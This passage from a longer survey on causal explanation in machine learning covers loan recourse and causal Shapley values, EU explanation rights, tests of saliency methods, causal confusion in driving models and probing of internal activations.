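Rerunning a model on a changed input shows how the model responds to that change. This may not tell a refused loan applicant what to do, because she cannot change one number on her application and keep the rest of her life the same. If she earns more, she will probably save more too, and the bank's model may use both figures.

### Three questions about one refused loan

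Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if income + 2 × savings is at least 10. An applicant has an income of 4 and savings of 2, so she scores 8 and the model refuses her. Suppose also that her savings are half her income because she puts aside a fixed share of what she earns. She might ask three different causal questions:

| Question | What changes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input question: what income figure would have led the model to approve? | The income input only | 2 more: 6 + 2 × 2 = 10 |
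| Advice question: how much more must she earn to get the loan? | Her income in the world, and her savings with it | 1 more: 5 + 2 × 2.5 = 10 |
| Repayment question: would higher savings make her more likely to repay? | Her savings in the world | The model's formula does not settle it |

The first two answers are both correct, although one is twice the other, because they describe different interventions. The input question is a case of the input claim from the first section, and the bank can answer it by running its model again. To answer the advice question, the bank also needs to know what happens to her savings when she earns more.

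Whether savings help people repay is a question about the world alone. They might, because someone with money set aside can keep up her payments after losing a job. Or careful people might both save and repay, with the money itself making no difference. The model could predict repayment equally well in either case. But if only carefulness matters, an applicant who builds up savings just to qualify gets the loan without becoming a safer borrower, and the model becomes less accurate as more people do this.

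### Why advice needs a causal model

Researchers use "recourse" for the steps a person can take to reverse an unfavorable automated decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, warn against taking those steps directly from counterfactual explanations. The usual software searches for the input closest to the person's own that would have changed the decision, perhaps with limits such as not allowing age to decrease. It then presents the differences between the two inputs as changes the person should make.

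In their example, a model approves a loan if salary + 5 × bank balance is at least $225,000, and the applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. The usual software would suggest a salary $25,000 higher or a balance $5,000 higher. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. Savings from her current salary account for $22,500 of her balance, so the other $2,500 came from elsewhere. If that $2,500 stays fixed and her salary rises to $85,000, her balance becomes $28,000 and her score is exactly $225,000.

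Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual explanation generally produces the case it describes only if those features do not affect any others. In the first loan example, the failure is harmless. An applicant who follows the answer to the input question and earns 2 more also raises her savings to 3 and her score to 12, so she has worked harder than necessary. In other cases the advice may not work. Advice based on a model of rice yields might be to choose a field at a higher altitude, but if every extra 100 meters lowers the temperature by one degree, the cold could cancel the predicted gain.

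One proposal is to search for the action that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest input, and to use a structural causal model to work out everything the action would change. This approach can also represent actions more realistically. For example, someone who borrows from her family to increase her bank balance can keep saving from her salary. People can't set their own credit score directly, but paying off a debt may change it. A new job may change both income and length of employment.

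The team tried this on a German credit dataset, using gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. For 50 people whom the model classed as risky, advice based on nearest counterfactuals took an average of 39% more effort to follow than the causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual was to wait six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less.

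These percentages illustrate how much causal assumptions can matter, but they are not evidence that real applicants would save effort. The team assumed the causal graph, estimated its equations from data and measured effort with a formula of its own, and nobody acted on the advice. The team also proved that, given the causal model, the best action never takes more effort than an allowed action taken from a counterfactual explanation.

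Wrong causal assumptions can also produce bad advice. Suppose the bank tells the first applicant to earn 1 more, but she saves only a quarter of any extra income. Her savings rise to 2.25 and her score to 9.5, and the bank refuses her again. If income and savings are correlated only because people from wealthy families have more of both, a raise might not affect her savings at all, and she would need to earn the full 2 more. The bank knows its formula exactly, but has to estimate or assume how her income affects her savings.

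### Shapley values with causes from the world

Marginal Shapley values, which seemed the better choice for the input claim in the previous section, ignore any effect that one feature has on another in the world. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, include these effects by changing the meaning of v(S). It becomes the model's expected output when someone sets the features in S to the applicant's values in the world, and whatever depends on them changes too:

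v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here f is the model, X is the full set of features, and x_S is the applicant's values for the features in S. The rest of the Shapley formula stays the same.

Suppose the average applicant for the first loan has an income of 6 and savings of 3, and so scores 12. The refused applicant scores 4 less. Marginal Shapley values split this shortfall equally between income and savings, at −2 each. In the causal version, setting her income first also lowers her savings, so income accounts for all 4 points and savings for none. Setting her savings first leaves income at the average, so savings and income account for 2 points each. Averaged over both orders, income gets −3 and savings −1. Income's −3 is made up of a direct effect of −2, through the income input, and an indirect effect of −1, through savings.

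If family wealth were the common cause of income and savings, the causal version would also give −2 and −2, because setting her income would not change her savings. The attribution therefore depends on what we assume causes the applicants' savings, even though the model is the same.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for one day in October 2012 and one in December, both with temperatures of about 13 degrees Celsius. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values also attributed them partly to the season, which led to different explanations for the two days because 13 degrees is mild for December but not for October. Users of the method must supply a rough order of causes, such as season before weather, but not a complete causal model.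 They must also decide whether features at the same level share a hidden common cause or affect one another.

Causal Shapley values include the causal link that the advice question depends on, but they still compare the applicant with an average and do not yield the advice to earn 1 more. They also divide up the model's prediction rather than the actual outcome, so the repayment question remains open. For marginal attributions, the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues rules out reliably inferring such advice from the numbers when models are flexible.

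### From an accurate model to a claim about the world

Many scientists do use explanations to answer questions like the one about repayment. They train a model to predict something, explain how the model does it, and treat the explanation as a finding about the thing they are studying. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this does not work even with an excellent model and an excellent explanation. Their argument has five steps:

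1. To check that a model is reliable, researchers compare its predictions with what happened.
2. To check that an explanation is faithful, they compare it with the model.
3. A claim such as "savings make people repay" concerns the causes that produced the outcomes.
4. Neither check compares the model's workings with those causes.
5. A model that works differently from the world can therefore pass both checks, so passing them does not justify the claim.

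The first of their three supporting cases is a study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Heat maps highlighted several features, including the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches, so the networks did rely on the markers, as the heat maps indicated. But the markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks' performance fell by about half on images from new hospitals.

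In the second case, the misleading feature predicts correctly on all the data anyone can test. Suppose sick patients always lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones. A model that detects the position and a model that detects the disease will make identical predictions on all available images, so collecting more will not help to tell them apart. Researchers would need images in which the disease varies but the position does not. They could, for example, add signs of disease to an image without changing the position, or find a ward that positions every patient in the same way. Both require knowledge of the disease or the hospital that the model and its explanation do not provide. A bank would face the same problem if careful people always had higher savings.

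The third case is a model whose outputs match the world on every possible input. Two such models can reach the same outputs by different internal steps, and at most one of them may match the world's mechanism. This case seems to prove less than the other two. If "every possible input" includes people who received their savings at random, a model that always predicted their repayment correctly would be enough to answer the repayment question, whatever its internal steps were, leaving only the mechanism unknown. In practice, a bank could not know its model was this good without running the experiment.

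Oh and Jin also consider building causal knowledge into the model from the start, so that it can only work in the way the world is thought to work. They accept that a faithful explanation might then describe the world correctly, but the knowledge would come from the model's designer, not from the explanation.

They conclude that an explanation can suggest how the world might work but cannot, without other evidence, show how it does work. Even a suggestion needs some outside support before it is worth taking seriously, because a heat map highlights a marker in the image the same way it highlights a diseased lung. A bank that found its model relied heavily on savings could hypothesize that savings help borrowers repay, then test this by adding to the savings of randomly chosen borrowers and checking whether they repaid more often than the others.

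### Whether every question of explanation is causal

Karimi, the first author of the recourse paper, goes further in the 2026 position paper described in the first section and argues that explaining an AI system always means answering a causal question. The paper sorts such questions into three pairs:

- Data: what explains how the data are distributed, and what factors produced them?
- Model: how does the model turn inputs into outputs, and how do its internal mechanisms work?
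- Decision: why did the model make this decision, and why would it have differed with another input?

Karimi links the pairs to association, intervention and counterfactuals respectively, then states two theorems about what it takes to answer all six questions. Under the sufficiency theorem, the true structural causal model is enough if it has no causal cycles, omits no common causes, and has well-defined background variables. It is enough because the model's equations and background distribution determine what people will observe, what any intervention will do, and what would have happened in a particular case.

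The necessity theorem states that a proposed causal model must give a wrong or incomplete answer to at least one of the six questions if it differs from the true model in any equation or in the distribution of its background variables.

The necessity theorem adds very little to the definitions and assumptions behind it. Karimi defines an "accurate and complete" answer as one that exactly matches the true causal model's answer, and also assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. A model that differs from the true one must therefore answer at least one question differently, and that answer is wrong by definition.

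The assumption is also false unless it excludes some models that differ only trivially. Suppose an applicant's savings are half her income plus some unrecorded money from other sources. One causal model measures this money in dollars and another in cents. They have different equations and background distributions, but they make the same predictions about observed savings, the effects of a raise, and what would have happened to any applicant under different circumstances. Karimi defends the assumption only for models whose causal arrows point in different directions, which an intervention can tell apart, but these two models have the same arrows.

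Karimi denies that the theorems are a tautology and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, which researchers use as a standard although they can rarely build it. Such a standard can be useful, for example for identifying what the usual recourse software gets wrong. But the standard comes from the definition, and the theorems give no independent reason to accept it. Someone who doubts that explanation is always causal could reject the definition and would then have no need to accept the theorems' conclusions.

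Although answering all six questions requires the whole causal model, any one person may need only part of it. The refused applicant, for example, can get correct advice from the bank's formula and the effect of her income on her savings, without knowing what determines her income. Karimi accepts that partial causal models are useful, and that associations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or anomalies.

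Engineers already have a complete causal model of any neural network they run. Its variables are the values computed at each step, its equations are in the code and the learned numbers, and its background conditions are the input and any random numbers. By the sufficiency theorem, engineers have accurate and complete answers to every question about the network. Yet, as the first section noted, nobody can read a reason directly off the numbers, which may seem hard to reconcile with the theorems.

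Karimi describes mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts, as exact causal discovery on the network's computation, but notes that nobody can follow billions of small steps. Both are true because Karimi's definition does not require an answer to be short enough to understand. Researchers therefore need to group the steps into a smaller causal model whose variables people can understand. Explaining a network mainly means simplifying a known causal model correctly, whereas explaining the world often means finding an unknown one.

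Karimi distinguishes the two causal models, but "why would the decision have differed with another input?" can still refer to either. For the first loan, the answer is 2 more in income under the bank's formula alone, and 1 more when the formula is combined with a causal model of the applicant's finances. A bank cannot tell from the words "accurate and complete" which answer to send her.

### What European law requires

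In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a company must tell someone after an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the information it sent her indicated that her credit was very good, and the Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was untrue.

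The Court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles her to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The word "actually" means it must also be faithful to the procedure behind the decision. If Dun & Bradstreet did produce one result for her and another for the phone operator, it must explain how it reached the one used in the decision.

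The Court added that the Vienna court could find that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result was sufficiently transparent and intelligible. This does not oblige every lender to provide counterfactual explanations. Such an explanation concerns the input question. The bank in the first example could tell its applicant, "With an income of 6 instead of 4, the model would have approved the loan," without having to work out that earning 5 would be enough.

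That suits the purpose the Court gives for the explanation, which is to let people express their views on an automated decision and contest it. If the bank recorded the applicant's income as 4 when it was 6, the answer to the input question shows that the bank refused her the loan because of the mistake. But if the bank's record is correct and she treats the answer as advice, she will aim for twice the raise she needs.

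The Vienna court also worried that a company could give a false explanation undetected. If a company claims that the relevant information includes trade secrets or other people's data, the Court requires it to give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An authority that has the formula and the applicant's data can recalculate her score and compare the result with the explanation.

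Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation, which the deployer (the organization using the AI system) must provide. It covers decisions that are based on the output of certain high-risk systems and significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

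The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but does not appear to have postponed Article 86, which is not among the 11 changes listed in an independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. However, under the amended Article 113, the rules that classify credit-scoring systems as high-risk apply only from December 2, 2027. Article 86 depends on that classification, so a refused applicant probably cannot make much use of it before then.

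Explaining the system's role in the procedure requires causal knowledge of the bank as well as its model. If a loan officer refuses everyone who scores below 10, the score decides the outcome, but if the officer would have refused the applicant anyway because she had not proved her identity, the score made no difference. Explaining the "main elements" of the decision may also involve the input question, but Article 86 does not mention what different data would have changed or what the applicant should do next. Neither Article 86 nor the GDPR right, as the Court interprets it, requires the bank to show her that higher savings make people more likely to repay.

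## Tests of explanation methods against known causes

A supervisory authority can check an explanation of a short scoring formula by recalculating the score. It has no comparable check for a neural network, where the explanation is often the only account of the decision. Researchers therefore make or find models whose decisive input they already know, and test whether an explanation method identifies that input.

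Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of "the right answer" in such a test. It can be the feature that determines the label in the data, or the feature that influences the model's output. For the COVID-19 networks that relied on X-ray markers, the disease determines the label, but the markers influence the output, so a faithful explanation of the model has to include them.

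Some tests plant the cause in the data and assume that the model will use it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) pastes circles, squares and triangles onto crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures and trains a network to name the shape. The test counts any highlighting of the background as an error, which seems fair because the background gives no clue to the shape. Treating the shape as the right answer is riskier, because a network might recognize squares by a single corner, and a heatmap that highlighted only that corner would score lower despite being faithful.

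Other tests intervene on the model's input to find out what it uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on a set of computer-drawn birds, made by Hesse and colleagues, whose beaks, wings and other parts the software can leave out. The importance of part j is

g(j) = f(x) − f(x without part j)

where f(x) is the model's output for the complete bird. If the score for a species falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the wings disappear, the wings have an importance of 0.7. Because the birds are drawings, removing a part leaves no hole or smudge that could affect the output by itself.

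This answer key measures only the effect of removing one object at a time. Suppose a car brakes if it detects a stop sign or a pedestrian, and a scene contains both. The car still brakes if either one is removed, so each has an importance of zero, although the car would drive on if both were gone. Shapley values, with an empty street as the baseline, would give each object half the credit, so they would fail the test even though they aren't wrong about the model.

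### Heat maps that ignore the model

The best-known test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), checks only whether heat maps depend on the model at all, which is a much weaker requirement than being correct. The researchers took trained image networks and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until no learned weights remained. At each step they recomputed the heat map and compared it with the original.

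A second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. If a method produced the same map for a CT scan whether the network was trained on real diagnoses or randomly assigned ones, the map would explain nothing about the link between scans and diagnoses.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer of the network to highlight broad regions. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed no matter how many layers the team randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.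 A viewer may therefore find a crisp outline of a bird convincing even if it reflects nothing the network has learned about birds.

In the Integrated Gradients map, the bird remained recognizable after the team randomized many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped matching the original almost at once. The method multiplies an averaged gradient by the input's difference from a baseline, so the input image is still visible in the map. Anyone who looked only at the map's brightness could have missed the change.

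The failures may be partly due to the test images, because a heat map has little else to highlight when an image contains a single object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that each model needed, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed this modified test.

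More recent methods also pass the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes HiT, an image model that produces heat maps as part of its own computation. The maps changed considerably when the team randomized the model's weights, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The test is too weak to support that conclusion. Swapping the bright and dark areas of a perfectly faithful map would produce a map that highlights the wrong regions but still changes with the weights, so it would pass too.

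### A shortcut that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods on a problem closer to the one engineers face. They planted shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. For a model that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as shortcuts, and repeated the tests with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

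They then checked that each model had learned the shortcut. They added the tag to images the model had placed in other classes and counted how often its prediction switched to the tagged class. If it switched more than 85% of the time, they counted the model as relying on the shortcut. A normal model had to switch less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class. This intervention established the input claim before they used any explanation method.

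The scores below measure how visually similar each method's heat map is to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Identical images score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

| Method | Hands: model relies on tag | Hands: model ignores tag | Dogs: model relies on tag | Dogs: model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
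| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. All four methods highlighted the tag both when the model relied on it and when the model ignored it, so a highlighted tag was very little evidence of which model was being explained. With the dogs, the gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal for the model that ignored the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's reliance on background blur.

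An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one, where no heat map can highlight it. The two models' maps did differ on such images. On the hand X-rays, their similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for every method except Guided Backpropagation, which scored 0.75. But an engineer usually has no clean model to compare hers with, and the difference would not have revealed a tag anyway.

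The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who had not been warned about shortcuts gave a model that relied on one a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations seem to have made people warier, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only those using concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Concept scores measure how much a model depends on a feature the user names, so they help only if someone has already thought of the shortcut.

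*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure of how well any type of explanation can reveal an unknown shortcut, and argues, more hopefully, that some types may be effective. Even so, success with a planted tag is a poor guide to success with real shortcuts, because a tag is small and visible and the tester knows where it is. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner, which may not leave a mark in any one place. Galinkin (2022) notes in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that developers can also deliberately hide a model's bias from these methods, not only SHAP.

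### When methods disagree

Engineers rarely have a known cause to test against, so many of them compare several explanation methods instead. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a case in which a bankruptcy made the refusal of a loan more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another.

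The interviews led to six measures of agreement. Suppose one method lists the three most important inputs behind a refusal as debts, income and savings, in that order, and another lists debts, missed payments and income. The lists share two of the three inputs, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Only debts hold the same place in both, so their rank agreement is 1/3. If the methods also disagree about whether the debts counted for or against the applicant, their signed rank agreement is 0.

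Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to data on criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The methods disagreed more about the loan applicants, who had 20 features each, than about the defendants, who had seven. For the news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the 11 most important words. For the photographs, LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of an input, ranked large patches of the image similarly to a sampling version of SHAP, with a correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of only 0.001.

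The team then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen students, researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favorite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. SHAP compares the case with a baseline, while the gradient measures the effect of a small change, so taking a vote among methods would mix answers to different questions. Agreement is also weak evidence that the methods are right. LIME and SHAP both alter patches of the image, so they may agree because they share a procedure. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training the model to make explanation methods agree. This makes the explanations more consistent, but they describe a different model and could all be wrong about it.

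A test with a known answer can show which explanation method is right, at least on the question tested. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine widely used methods on black-and-white images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations. They also cite a review that counted more than 400 measures of explanation quality, and several studies that found many common measures unreliable. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose largely giving up on explaining opaque models to users after the fact and having experts verify the outputs instead, although they accept that the tools can help with debugging. The tests support the narrower conclusion that nobody should trust a method before testing it on a similar model and question. They aren't evidence against interventions, which supplied the right answers for the tests.

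### Masking what a steering network attends to

Interventions can also check an explanation when nobody has planted a cause. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, did this with a network that steers a car using one front camera. Its heat map comes from an attention layer, which is part of the network's own computation. The procedure has five steps:

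1. The network converts each camera image into a grid of 200 cells, each described by 64 numbers.
2. The attention layer gives every cell a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The network multiplies each cell's numbers by its weight before it computes how sharply to turn.
3. Software enlarges the grid of weights into a heat map and scatters 500 points over it, most densely where the weights are high.
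4. A clustering program groups points that lie close together, and the outline of each group marks one highlighted region.
5. The software blacks out one region at a time, runs the network again and measures how much worse its steering becomes. It deletes regions that made no difference from the map.

In about seven hours of driving recorded by the company Comma.ai, 62% of the highlighted regions had no effect on the steering. In an hour of highway driving from a research center at Berkeley, 58% had no effect.

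Kim and Canny explain that an attention layer has to pass on anything that might matter. It gives weight to bushes in places where road signs often stand, and later layers detect that there is no sign. The weight on the bushes is part of the computation, but it does not make them a cause of the turn. Adding attention hardly affected accuracy. On the Comma.ai test data, the average steering error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a setting, and 2.54 degrees for a similar network without it.

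The percentages are approximate for several reasons. A black patch on the road is an unnatural input that may have effects of its own. If the network can steer by either of two lane markings, masking one at a time will make both look irrelevant, like the stop sign and the pedestrian in the earlier example. Kim and Canny describe their criterion both as a change in the output and as a loss of accuracy, but masking a region might change the steering without making it less like the human driver's. They also do not state how large an effect had to be to count.

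In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) of Waymo added ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet, a driving model that works from a top-down drawing of the scene. The resulting heat maps were vague and again highlighted too much of the scene. Kim and Bansal then forced the information through a narrow channel and got maps that highlighted only a few vehicles, with slightly better accuracy. To achieve this, they also fed the road layout directly to the model through a second channel. The layout can therefore affect the path even where the heat map is dark, so a sparse map is easier to read but may leave out a cause.

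### The brake light on the dashboard

A network could drive dangerously even if its heat map passed every masking test. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary networks that learn to drive by copying a person. Network A receives a picture of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learned to brake only when the light is on.

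A rough calculation shows why training does not correct this. Suppose the driver brakes 100 times in an hour of video with 20 frames a second, and the light comes on one frame after she presses the pedal and goes off one frame after she releases it. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on will be wrong for two frames each time she brakes, or 200 out of 72,000, so it matches her 99.7% of the time. The errors fall on the few frames in which a driver has to react to something new. But when this network controls the car, the light stays off until the car brakes, and the car does not brake until the light is on, so it never starts to brake, even for a pedestrian.

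A faithful heat map of network A would highlight the dashboard light, even with a pedestrian straight ahead, because changing the light changes the output and removing the pedestrian does not. An engineer who knew that braking turns the light on could then see that the network was using an effect of braking as if it were a cause. She could not learn this from the map alone, because a network that correctly brakes for the brake lights of the car in front would also produce a map highlighting a red light.

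Finding the fault also does not fix the network. The engineer could cover the dashboard and train again, which gives network B. In real driving data, however, the car's speed and recent positions also reveal whether the driver was already braking. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two versions of a driving network in a realistic video game, one with a record of the car's past positions and one without. The version with the record predicted held-out driving better, with an error score of 0.83 compared with 0.99 for the other version. When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance the other version did and averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. This pattern is consistent with causal confusion, in which extra information improves a network's predictions but worsens its driving, although the number of collisions varied widely and the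 experiment did not trace them to a particular input.

De Haan and colleagues confirmed the effect in games and simple control tasks, where they could plant the misleading input. For example, they displayed the player's previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the network that received the number as input predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

Their remedy has two stages. First, they train a single network, hiding a different random selection of inputs each time and giving it a list of the hidden ones. With n inputs, this produces 2ⁿ possible drivers in one network, each relying on a different set of supposed causes. Then they intervene to find the best set, either by letting the candidates act and comparing their total scores, or by asking an expert what to do in the situations where the candidates' actions differ most. They use a simple statistical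 model to estimate from the results which inputs help and which do harm, so they don't have to try every combination.

Letting the candidates act identified the true causes in the two control tasks after tens of attempts. In Pong and one other game, it raised the score to that of a network that had never seen the misleading number. Asking the expert helped in the control tasks but not in the games. The method needs inputs that separate the causes from the distractions, and with images the team had to train another network to produce them. The team did not test the method on driving, where candidates that drive badly would have to control a car, at least in a simulator.

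### The same fault in current driving models

Many newer planners are end-to-end models, which compute a path from camera images with a single trained system. Those images seldom include a dashboard light, but the planners usually also receive the car's own speed and recent motion. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes how planners use these figures as a shortcut instead of interpreting the scene. It proposes a planner with one branch that plans from the surroundings alone, and reports that this planner relies less on the shortcut and performs better in complex scenes. *Not All History Helps* (2026) finds that a planner's record of its earlier plans is useful in steady driving but can mislead it when the car brakes, stops or sets off again. The paper proposes suppressing the record when it becomes unreliable.

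The usual way of scoring planners can hide the fault. An open-loop test compares the planned path with what a human driver did in a recording, so the planner's actions don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in a simulator, where its actions do have effects. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted the open-source driving software openpilot and tried several kinds of further training. Longer imitation of recorded driving gave the lowest open-loop error in its group but added the most at-fault failures in the simulator.

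In another closed-loop challenge, *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports that its planner lost most of its points through at-fault collisions, mainly because it did not start braking for slow or stationary vehicles ahead. This failure is what one would expect from the brake-light example, but the paper does not establish that copied motion caused it. The team added a separate emergency brake triggered by an object detector, which may prevent a crash whatever the planner has learned.

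Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, tested whether interventions can identify bad causes of a decision. They wrote a toy planner that brakes for real hazards, for roadside mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. One method removed each object in turn and flagged those whose removal changed the plan most. It found 92% of the planted shortcuts (the mailboxes and sunny-weather billboards), but only 34% of the objects it flagged were shortcuts. Many of the others were vehicles and pedestrians that the planner was right to brake for. The method correctly measured how much each object influenced the plan, but not whether that influence was justified.

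Guo and colleagues then added a rule that uses an object's position, speed and type to judge whether it could matter to the car. With this rule, 95% of the flagged objects were shortcuts, and the method still found 89% of all the shortcuts. The test favors the rule because most of the planted objects are away from the road. The rule would also miss the brake light and the car's own speed, since neither is an object on the street.

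The same audit of SparseDrive, a public planner trained on real driving, covered 81 recorded scenes. On average, objects that could matter influenced the path 9.5 times as much as objects that could not. Yet the most influential irrelevant object in a scene typically moved the path as much as an average relevant one. This compares the largest of several dozen values with an average, so it probably overstates the problem. Hiding the flagged objects raised the average open-loop error only from 0.89 to 0.96 meters. Guo and colleagues conclude that this error does not reflect what a planner relies on, although the small increase could also mean that some of the hidden objects were useful.

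Researchers have tried many ways to stop models from relying on misleading inputs, and *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several for driving. ChauffeurNet, for instance, randomly hides the car's past motion during training. But removing one misleading input may only lead a model to rely on another. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone controller that copied its own last speed command. When the team withheld the command, the controller used the drone's measured speed instead.

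Withholding an input was enough in a different robotics problem, where Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small module to correct a robot's movements. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that the module should not receive the movement it is meant to correct, but still describes causal confusion as an unsolved problem. Some researchers dispute that diagnosis and blame the difference between the situations in the training data and those that the model's own actions lead to. Under either diagnosis, each case has so far needed its own fix. The only fix shown to work in more than one case is the laborious one of repeatedly asking an expert what to do in the situations the model reaches.

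## Experiments on a model's internal parts

Changing an input can show that a pedestrian's pixels made a car brake, but not how the network represented those pixels. The car stopped for the man in the red coat because he activated the part of the network that detects brake lights, which a test on the input alone would have missed. To test claims about what happens inside the network, researchers in mechanistic interpretability experiment on its activations, the numbers that the units in each layer compute for a particular input.

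### Reading a concept from a layer

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a concept from a layer's activations. The usual kind computes

z = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. It answers "pedestrian" if z is above zero. Researchers train w and b on labeled examples, leave the network itself unchanged, and check the probe on new examples.

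An accurate probe does not show that the network detects people. Suppose one layer of the toy car that brakes for painted stripes records only stripes. Pedestrians are in view at 80% of crosswalks and absent from 90% of other locations. If half the locations are crosswalks, a probe that outputs "pedestrian" whenever it finds stripes is right 85% of the time.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) removed such clues by using pairs of simulated street scenes that were identical except for the pedestrian. They tested five small models that answer questions about images, one in two versions and another fine-tuned for driving. Probes detected almost perfectly whether a pedestrian was present from the middle-to-late layers of the image-processing part onward. They were much less accurate at detecting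 which way the pedestrian was walking, and accuracy fell quickly with the person or object's distance from the camera.

In some cases a probe could read the right answer from a model's activations even though the model answered wrongly. A driving model might likewise contain the information that a pedestrian is ahead but not use it. Joshi and colleagues cite a study by Elazar and colleagues in which how easily a property could be read from a language model did not correlate with how important it was to the model's task. A successful probe for pedestrians therefore supports only the claim that information about them is available in the probed layer.

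### Removing and copying activations

To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers edit the activations and let the rest of the computation run. Ablation replaces an activation with zero or with its average value. Activation patching replaces it with its value from another run. Steering shifts the activations by a chosen amount in a particular direction, such as the w found by a probe.

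For the braking car, an engineer could run the model on a stored image with a pedestrian, then on the same image with the pedestrian painted out. She could then rerun the original image, but replace the values of the few units she thinks respond to pedestrians with their values from the second run. If the model no longer brakes, those units influenced the braking.

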